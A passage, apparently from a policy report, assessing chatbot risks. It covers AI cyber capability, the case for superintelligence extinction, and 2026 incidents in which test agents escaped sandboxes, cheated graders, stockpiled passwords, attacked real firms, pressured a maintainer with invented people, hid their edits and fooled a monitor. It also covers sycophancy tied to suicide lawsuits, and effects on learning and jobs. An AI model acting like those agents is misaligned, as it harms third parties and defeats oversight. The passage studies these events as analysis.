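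The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reached a similar conclusion. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved most in simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million of free use at the time, so people may have been looking harder. In curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. But Mozilla thought it was as good as elite human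 researchers. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly improved by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus quotes someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", in part because outsiders could not test the model. Outsiders have since confirmed the jump in its ability to exploit flaws, which partly answers that complaint. Marcus himself thought that Mythos probably wasn't artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, but that AI can cause harm without being AGI.

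Criminals or a hostile state could do enormous damage with such a model, for instance by shutting down hospitals or power stations. It's harder to see how they would cause human extinction, and defenders can use the same models to fix flaws first. Epoch expected that wide access would force people to fix flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. In the break-even test, hacking by people therefore looks more like a severe harm that society could recover from. The danger is different if an AI system hacks for its own purposes.

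### The argument that superintelligence would kill everyone

The best-known case for expecting a catastrophe comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Nobody can tell from a system's parameters what it will try to achieve.
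2. Training a system to succeed at difficult tasks makes it behave as though it wants things. It keeps working towards an outcome and finds ways round obstacles.
3. The system's aims will differ from those its developers intended. Evolution shaped people to have descendants, yet people invented contraception.
4. A superintelligence with almost any such aims would have reasons to take the resources that people need to live, and to prevent them from switching it off or building a rival.
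5. It would win. A beginner can't predict which moves a chess program will make, but can predict who will lose.
6. Humanity gets only one try. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They want an international ban.

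The first premise is widely accepted, since developers themselves describe their models as hard to interpret. But the conclusion also depends on most of the other five. Someone who gave each of those five an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the whole argument at about 33%. Yudkowsky has criticised this kind of multiplication, arguing that premises are often true or false together and that people tend to be too cautious about each one. His criticism is fair, but the premises are still uncertain.

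Many critics dispute the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not inspect people's aims or correct them halfway, whereas developers test their models and retrain them. LLMs also learn from human writing, and may pick up ordinary human values from it. One reply is that a model trained to do well on tests may learn to pass them without being safe when nobody is testing it.

People also dispute that there is only one try. If models improve gradually, they should fail in small ways before they can fail in fatal ones, and developers can learn from the small failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think those lessons may not apply to a system that could take power, because it faces different choices from one that couldn't. As for who would win, those who see AI as a normal technology doubt that intelligence alone gives so much power when factories take years to build.

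All six premises could be true without LLMs being dangerous, if LLMs never become superintelligent. The argument is about what would happen after that.

### The agents that left their tests

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had broken into real companies during cybersecurity tests. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself using software tools. In a typical test, the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret piece of data, called the "flag". Testers often switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers get, to find out everything the model can do.

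OpenAI had given its agents a set of 898 such tasks and intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But during training in May and June, agents had found ways to leave notes for one another in an internal software-download service and to reach the internet through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in July, agents that were stuck on their tasks rebuilt this message board and began to share passwords and divide up the work. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

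Some of the agents looked for answers on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers, took some private data and obtained login details for its messaging platform. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, and that it did not know at first which model was responsible. The agents also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

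The agents gained nothing by it. Most had already got the right flag by cheating, but they had read online that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version didn't do. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the problem. A few refused to take part. One stopped because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others gave up their own tasks and collected passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". This is the closest any of the incidents comes to Yudkowsky and Soares's fourth premise, that a system seeks resources because they are useful for almost any purpose.

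OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". Existing safeguards might well have prevented it. In later tests, agents running with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also thinks its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board in late May, and the people handling the security response in July didn't know what it meant. Stronger agents would presumably find more flaws in the systems meant to contain them and leave less time to respond.

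OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and the company later found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to find a flag in a fictional scenario and told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

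| Model | What it did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | It downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | Fifteen systems ran it, and the model used stolen login details to enter a security company's database |
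| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a real company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic considers this case no more severe than the others |

Anthropic at first thought these were mainly failures of its set-up, because the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, after a fuller assessment, it had concluded instead that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's original decision to stop now looks like luck,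 because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had concealed its actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. It also searched about 481 million records and found no other case as bad. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This is progress, but 30% is still a high rate. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. If stronger models are better at justifying what they do, monitors that read their reasoning may become less useful.

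The third set of incidents occurred when AISI asked agents to find protected data on a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, as was then standard in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

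In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's four cases involved no concealment, but this case shows that this is not a general rule. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

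In some runs, the task was badly written and seemed impossible to complete within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the rule-breaking, because it also happened in some runs where the agents had what they needed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) calls it "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish in a way nobody wanted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report follow-up experiments in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

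These incidents are good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's second premise, because agents trained to complete difficult tasks kept going and found routes nobody had intended. There is much less evidence for the third, since most of the agents were still trying to do what someone had asked. That is only partly reassuring, because a much stronger system that did everything necessary to finish a task, and treated people as obstacles, could be very dangerous even without strange aims of its own.

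A ban on public chatbots would not have prevented any of these incidents unless it also stopped companies from building and testing the models. The agents were running in tests, without the usual safeguards, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never on sale.

### What has changed since 2024

Two years before the incidents, Seth Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked how far the LLMs of the time were from being able to take over the world. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, split the risk into two parts:

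risk of catastrophe = chance that AI can take over × chance that it does so catastrophically, if it can

For the first part, he drew on six abilities that earlier writers had thought a takeover might need. For the second, he asked whether LLMs had dangerous goals. The incidents are relevant to four of the abilities and to the question about goals.

| Characteristic | Baum's assessment in 2024 | Evidence from 2026 |
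|---|---|---|
| Increasing its own abilities | Possible in narrow areas, while human research and spending drove most progress | OpenAI's agents pooled discoveries and computing power from separate tests |
| Strategy | A major weakness, even in simple word puzzles | OpenAI's agents kept up an attack for days and divided the work |
| Manipulating people | Some ability, mainly in games and anecdotes | Mythos 5 invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer, without success |
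| Hacking | Useful as a tool for human hackers | Agents broke into several organisations without human direction |
| Dangerous goals | Uncertain, because LLMs might not understand the world well enough | Agents caused harm while pursuing a task, with no sign of a plan to take over |

Baum's other two abilities were inventing new technology and earning money, on which the incidents are not much of a guide.

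In 2024 Baum thought the probability that existing LLMs could take over was low, perhaps very low, mainly because they were so bad at planning. That reason no longer applies. But defeating every government on Earth is still enormously harder than breaking into a company. The OpenAI agents got in each other's way, and the attacks that people noticed ended soon afterwards. No agent has shown that it could keep control of anything important once people were trying to stop it.

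Baum did not think aggressive restrictions were warranted in 2024, but he recommended watching for changes in these characteristics and being ready to do more if warning signs appeared. Several have since appeared, so someone who agreed with his conclusion in 2024 has good reason to be more worried now.

### How likely is it?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimates the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

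Someone can work for a company whose products they consider low-risk and still, without contradiction, expect a one-in-ten chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. The low-risk rating is for one existing model under present conditions, while the estimate covers every model that anyone will build in that time. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 this year and doubles every year. After ten years the total risk is about 10%, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from the last two years. Somebody who believed this would have good reason to be alarmed, even while correctly calling today's models low-risk.

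A model can also get a low rating because it is too weak to do catastrophic harm, but that safety disappears as models improve. A low rating would be more reassuring if it showed that developers knew how to make a model trustworthy, and their record on this is mixed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of behaviour as bad as that in the July incidents.

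Estimates from larger groups are lower than Hubinger's, but older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. None of these groups had seen models like those of 2026. Estimates of this kind have no track record, so they are best read as summaries of informed opinion.

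Much of the disagreement is about whether LLMs can become far more capable than people. Baum cites Marcus's argument that LLMs recognise statistical patterns without forming a general understanding of the world, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that making models larger is not enough. If they are right, the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear will need some new invention, which could be a long way off. Marcus's view and Hubinger's estimate are both about the future, and they conflict. Still, progress since 2024 should make people less confident of a hard limit, because poor planning was one of the main signs of such a limit and recent models plan much better.

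A sceptic can still support some restrictions. In the earlier worked example, a restriction was worth having if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000. That is a thousandth of the total risk for someone who puts it at 10%, and a fortieth for someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 0.4%. Removing a fortieth of the risk is much harder, but a well-designed restriction might do it.

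## How does chatbot use affect health and learning?

In the break-even test, harm to chatbot users counts toward H, the ordinary harm that a restriction avoids. Researchers can study this harm without forecasting what future models will do, and they can run randomised trials for its milder forms. But suicides and psychotic episodes are too rare for a trial of ordinary size to detect, and the evidence on them consists mostly of lawsuits and one company's statistics about its own users.

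### How agreement can feed a crisis

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because the people who rate a model's answers often prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. The company later explained that it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal.

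In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its model to please users may therefore make it sycophantic without intending to.

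Long conversations can make this worse because an LLM writes each reply by continuing the whole text so far. Suppose a man writes that aircraft are following him, and the chatbot replies that he is right to be suspicious. That reply becomes part of the text and makes further agreement more likely. He offers more evidence, and the next reply builds on it. After several hundred messages, almost all of the text treats the delusion as fact. Something similar can happen when a person writes that their family would be better off without them, if the replies keep echoing their despair. A friend would probably get worried at some point and call someone. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

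Experiments support parts of this account, but researchers cannot ethically give a sycophantic chatbot to people with psychosis to see whether they get worse.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later confided in it. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from telling his family and helped him draft a note. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, and say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages. Fortune (2025) reported their claim that the company let the conversations continue because it put engagement ahead of his safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported their argument that OpenAI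 already blocks requests for copyrighted material and chose not to block requests about self-harm.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a court filing covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. It also said he had found information elsewhere and had bypassed the safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character. Much of this could be true alongside the family's account, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in its other replies. It is harder to establish whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to do so.

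The case is still pending. A California court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT lawsuits that one judge will handle together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reported twelve of these lawsuits in February 2026, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules that apply to defective products.

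Not all of the alleged victims are young. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, has filed suits for two people who are recovering from psychosis that they say resulted from months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge had refused to halt a separate case, in which ChatGPT allegedly fed a man's delusions before he killed his mother and himself. In October, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products are safe. They also accuse it of making users dependent through sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion.

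The growing number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how common the harm is, because publicity and active law firms bring more cases forward. But the suits show in detail how a conversation can go wrong, which surveys can't.

### More than a million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures on how many users show signs of mental health crises or emotional reliance. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users are in more than one group.

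In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If these rates had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning and 630,000 signs of psychosis or mania.

The true numbers could be quite different, because OpenAI uses software to find rare conversations and accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Suppose 1,000 in every million users are in crisis, and the software catches 900 of them but also flags one in 1,000 of the other users. It would then flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them wrongly.

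Even if OpenAI's figures were accurate, they wouldn't show whether ChatGPT causes crises, because they don't compare its users with otherwise similar people who don't use it. In a 2023 federal survey, about 5% of American adults said they had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many such people among them, even if it doesn't raise their risk.

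They also don't show whether the conversations help. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in 100 of those 1.35 million people, it would harm 13,500 people a week, and it could be helping just as many at the same time.

There is better evidence that chatbot design matters. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians on an October 2025 update, and estimates that the update reduced the share of responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Clinicians judged that, in difficult conversations, the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because OpenAI set the standards and chose the tests, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, such a large change would be hard to explain if design made no difference.

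The allegations continued after the update. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died six months later, in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports his family's claim that ChatGPT drew him into dark discussions of Stoic philosophy and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. If that is right, the improved safeguards failed in the kind of case they were meant for.

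Other companies' models have had similar weaknesses. A RAND Corporation study found that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide, but were inconsistent on less extreme questions whose answers could still hurt someone (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2025).

### Chatbots as treatment

Some chatbots help people with depression or anxiety, at least for a few weeks. Heinz and colleagues tested one called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). Of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, 106 got Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 went on a waiting list. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot,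 and the differences remained four weeks later.

This is a large effect, but part of it may come from the comparison with people on a waiting list, who know they are getting nothing and might have been helped by almost any attention. Therabot also differs from an ordinary chatbot. Its developers trained it on therapy conversations written for the purpose, and staff read its messages. Staff stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

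In a 2017 trial with a somewhat tougher comparison, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile gave 70 students either Woebot, an older chatbot that followed human-written scripts, or an electronic book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more with Woebot, but anxiety did not, and 17% of the students dropped out before the final questionnaire. Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists in an eight-week trial with 104 women in Ukraine. Anxiety scores fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapists. A chatbot may therefore be a poor substitute for people who can get a therapist, but many people don't have that option.

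People also stop using such tools. In 2020, Torous and colleagues pooled 18 trials of smartphone apps for depression and found that 26% of participants dropped out. The figure rose to 48% after they adjusted for unpublished trials. If the people who leave are the ones an app isn't helping, the results for those who stay will overstate its benefits.

None of this directly addresses the claims in the lawsuits. Trials like these usually exclude people with psychosis or an immediate risk of suicide, for whom an agreeable chatbot might be most dangerous. A treatment can help the average patient and still harm a few, and a trial with 200 participants would almost certainly miss a harm that affected one person in 10,000.

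In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it provides little evidence about what a ban would do.

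### An age limit or a safer design?

The evidence on mental health does not support a general limit on chatbot use. Nobody has shown that chatbots do more harm than good on average, some trials have found benefits, and a ban would also cover the great majority of users, who show no sign of crisis. The case for changing how chatbots are designed is much stronger. Almost nothing of value is lost when a chatbot ends a conversation about suicide methods or questions a delusion instead of going along with it, so B in the break-even test is close to zero.

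In their lawsuit, the Raines ask for age checks, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Mathias Habib's father goes further on age. In a statement that Tech Justice Law published, he accepts that AI will help to cure cancer and raise productivity, but says that "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old".

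*Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, in Issues in Science and Technology, presents a debate over whether to keep minors away from AI companions. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wants a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors. He argues that adolescents are unusually easy to manipulate and that companies profit from their dependence, so commercial pressure will undermine voluntary safeguards. Jonathan Zittrain and two Harvard colleagues reply that teenagers will need to be fluent with AI, and that blocking access takes the pressure off companies to build better chatbots.

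Zittrain and his colleagues think the main problem is that a chatbot can drift from one role to another. A teenager asks it for help with calculus, and weeks later it has become a friend or a therapist without anyone having chosen that. They would require minors to pick a role at the start of each conversation, and the chatbot would be locked into that role. A tutor would have different duties from a companion, and the companion role could be unavailable to everyone below a certain age.

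This seems the best of the proposals because it removes the riskiest use and keeps the homework help. But it would be hard to enforce, because a 15-year-old can lie about his age or tell a tutoring chatbot about his despair. In *How Social Media and Chatbot Bans Could Backfire*, Spichak quotes the researcher Amanda Third, who says that 70% of underage users stayed on social media after Australia banned them from it. Third, who sits on advisory boards for Google and Snapchat, worries that bans push young people towards less safe services. The article acknowledges that the data on chatbots aren't available yet.

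There are good general reasons to protect children more than adults. They have less experience judging what a chatbot writes, and we already limit what companies may sell them. But there is little direct evidence that chatbots harm children more. The treatment trials described above tested only adults, and the lawsuits involve people of many ages. An age limit would also do nothing for vulnerable adults. One contributor to Issues in Science and Technology makes this point about people with dementia, who may not understand that they are talking to a machine. Safer design would protect both children and vulnerable adults, and an age limit on companion chatbots is best used as an addition to it.

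### Practising with the answers at hand

To study learning, researchers have been able to give a chatbot to some classes and withhold it from others. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without any help.

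The pupils practised in three groups. One had only their textbook and notes. Another also had "GPT Base", which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of 2023. A third had "GPT Tutor", which used the same underlying model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints and hold back the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and mistakes that pupils often make.

| Help during practice | Score in practice, compared with textbook group | Score in the exam, compared with textbook group |
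|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring chatbot | 127% higher | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer, so they got through the problems without learning how to solve them. Yet they thought they had learned as much as the textbook group.

The experiment shows that a chatbot's design can determine whether it does harm, but not which part of the design mattered. The ordinary chatbot answered correctly only about half the time, while the tutor was given the solutions. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which might make their explanations more useful or copying more tempting. Although pupils using the tutor did far better in practice, they did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook.

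Other trials found gains. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria. Secondary-school pupils used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot based on GPT-4, to practise English twice a week with guidance from teachers. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills, enough to move an average pupil from 50th to about 38th in a class of 100. They also did better in their ordinary end-of-year exams.

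However, the pupils outside the programme got no extra lessons. Eighteen extra hours of English with a teacher in the room would probably have helped even without a chatbot, and the trial can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the chatbot. It is good evidence that schools can use chatbots in a way that helps, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the improvement.

Kestin and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in a study of 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student learned one topic in a well-taught class and another at home from an AI tutor that the teachers had designed. The students learned about twice as much from the tutor, usually in less time. But they were adults at a very selective university, and they took a test immediately after each lesson.

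### Do people lose skills they already have?

The most famous study of chatbot use and learning is also one of the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT split 54 people into three groups, which wrote short essays over three sessions with an LLM, a search engine or neither. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The LLM group had the weakest connections between brain regions, and after the first session 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The researchers called the result "cognitive debt".

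Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which they swapped methods, so the claim that the effect persists depends on nine people who had used an LLM and then wrote without one. In a published comment, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in how the paper reported its results. Less brain activity during a task isn't damage, since people's brains are also less active when a calculator does their long division. The finding about quotations is more convincing, but it shows only that people don't remember text they didn't write.

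Two studies from 2026 offer better evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin, both then at Anthropic, gave 52 software developers tasks using a programming tool that was new to them, and let half of them ask an AI assistant for help. The developers with the assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu and colleagues ran several experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants had an AI's help for about ten minutes with problems such as fractions or reading comprehension. When they then worked without it, they did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never had it.

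Neither experiment followed people for long. The best evidence on longer-term effects is a trial by Barcaui (2025), in which 120 undergraduates studied a topic with or without ChatGPT and took a surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT users scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%.

These studies are about learning something new or keeping up an effort. There is less evidence that experts lose abilities they have had for years, and the clearest comes from a different kind of AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced Polish doctors who had started using software that points out growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22% of patients, down from 28% before it was introduced. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so other changes could explain part of the drop. A similar decline in doctors who rely on an LLM for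 diagnosis would be serious, especially if the system failed.

### Limits for learners

Adults, like the Turkish pupils, seem to learn less when a chatbot does the work for them. But adults usually know what they are giving up, whereas the pupils couldn't tell that they were falling behind. A shopkeeper who has an LLM write a letter to the tax office may not care whether she could have written it herself, and a rule that made her do so would waste her time. A child, however, is at school to learn, and someone who never understood fractions can't notice when a chatbot gets them wrong.

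The evidence supports limits on how pupils use chatbots for schoolwork, but gives little support to a general limit or a ban for everyone under 18. A ban for minors would also take away the tutoring versions, and the loss could be greatest in places like Nigeria, where schools are short of good teachers. None of these experiments ran for longer than about four months, whereas a child spends more than ten years at school. The damage from copying answers might add up over that time, or pupils and teachers might learn to avoid it.

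A school can require the tutoring version in class, but pupils can still use the ordinary one at home, and software that claims to detect AI writing makes too many mistakes to justify punishing anyone on its results alone. The school does control how it marks, however. If grades depend on exams that pupils take in class without a chatbot, pupils gain nothing by copying their homework. A teacher who sets such exams often will also find out who hasn't learned the material while there is still time to help.

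## How does mass use affect work, public debate and resources?

Mass use of chatbots can harm people who have never used one, such as a graduate who can't find a first job or a household whose electricity bill rises because of new data centres. Harms to non-users count toward H in the break-even test, as does the harm to a pupil who copies homework from a chatbot, but the pupil mostly harms herself, while harms to non-users don't fall on the people who benefit. The usual remedy is a tax or rule aimed at the specific harm, so the case for a general limit on use depends on whether narrower remedies would work as well.

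### Jobs for young people

Employers can use LLMs to replace workers or to make them more productive, and higher productivity may be a reason to hire more people. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the net effect as still uncertain. Young workers may be the most exposed, because they tend to rely on what they learned from courses and textbooks, which LLMs have also learned, while older colleagues know things that nobody has written down.

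The most detailed evidence comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work an LLM could help with or take over, and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

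The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, while young workers left or lost their jobs at a lower rate. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly for help with tasks they do themselves.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that none of this proves AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026), both economists at Google, think the case for blaming AI is flawed, partly because exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT. The gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points, when Brynjolfsson's team adjusted for exposure to interest rates. That adjustment tests a common rival explanation, that higher interest rates hit the same occupations.

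Education makes much more difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for education, interest rates and remote work together leaves a gap of 8 points, with a margin of error from a 19-point fall to a 3-point rise. Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be affecting them because LLMs replace the kind of knowledge that people get from a degree. The case for AI as a cause is stronger because the team found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, and because the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

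France shows a similar pattern in hiring. In October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published *Generative AI*, with results from a joint project of the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris that used official records of permanent contracts. The French figures below cover November 2022 to March 2026 and come from Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

| Country and age group | What the researchers counted | Jobs most exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed |
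|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22 to 25 | People employed | Down 11% | Up 10% |
| France, 21 to 29 | New permanent contracts | Down 28% | Down 7.5% |
| France, 21 to 29 | Permanent contracts that ended | Down 23% | Down 6% |

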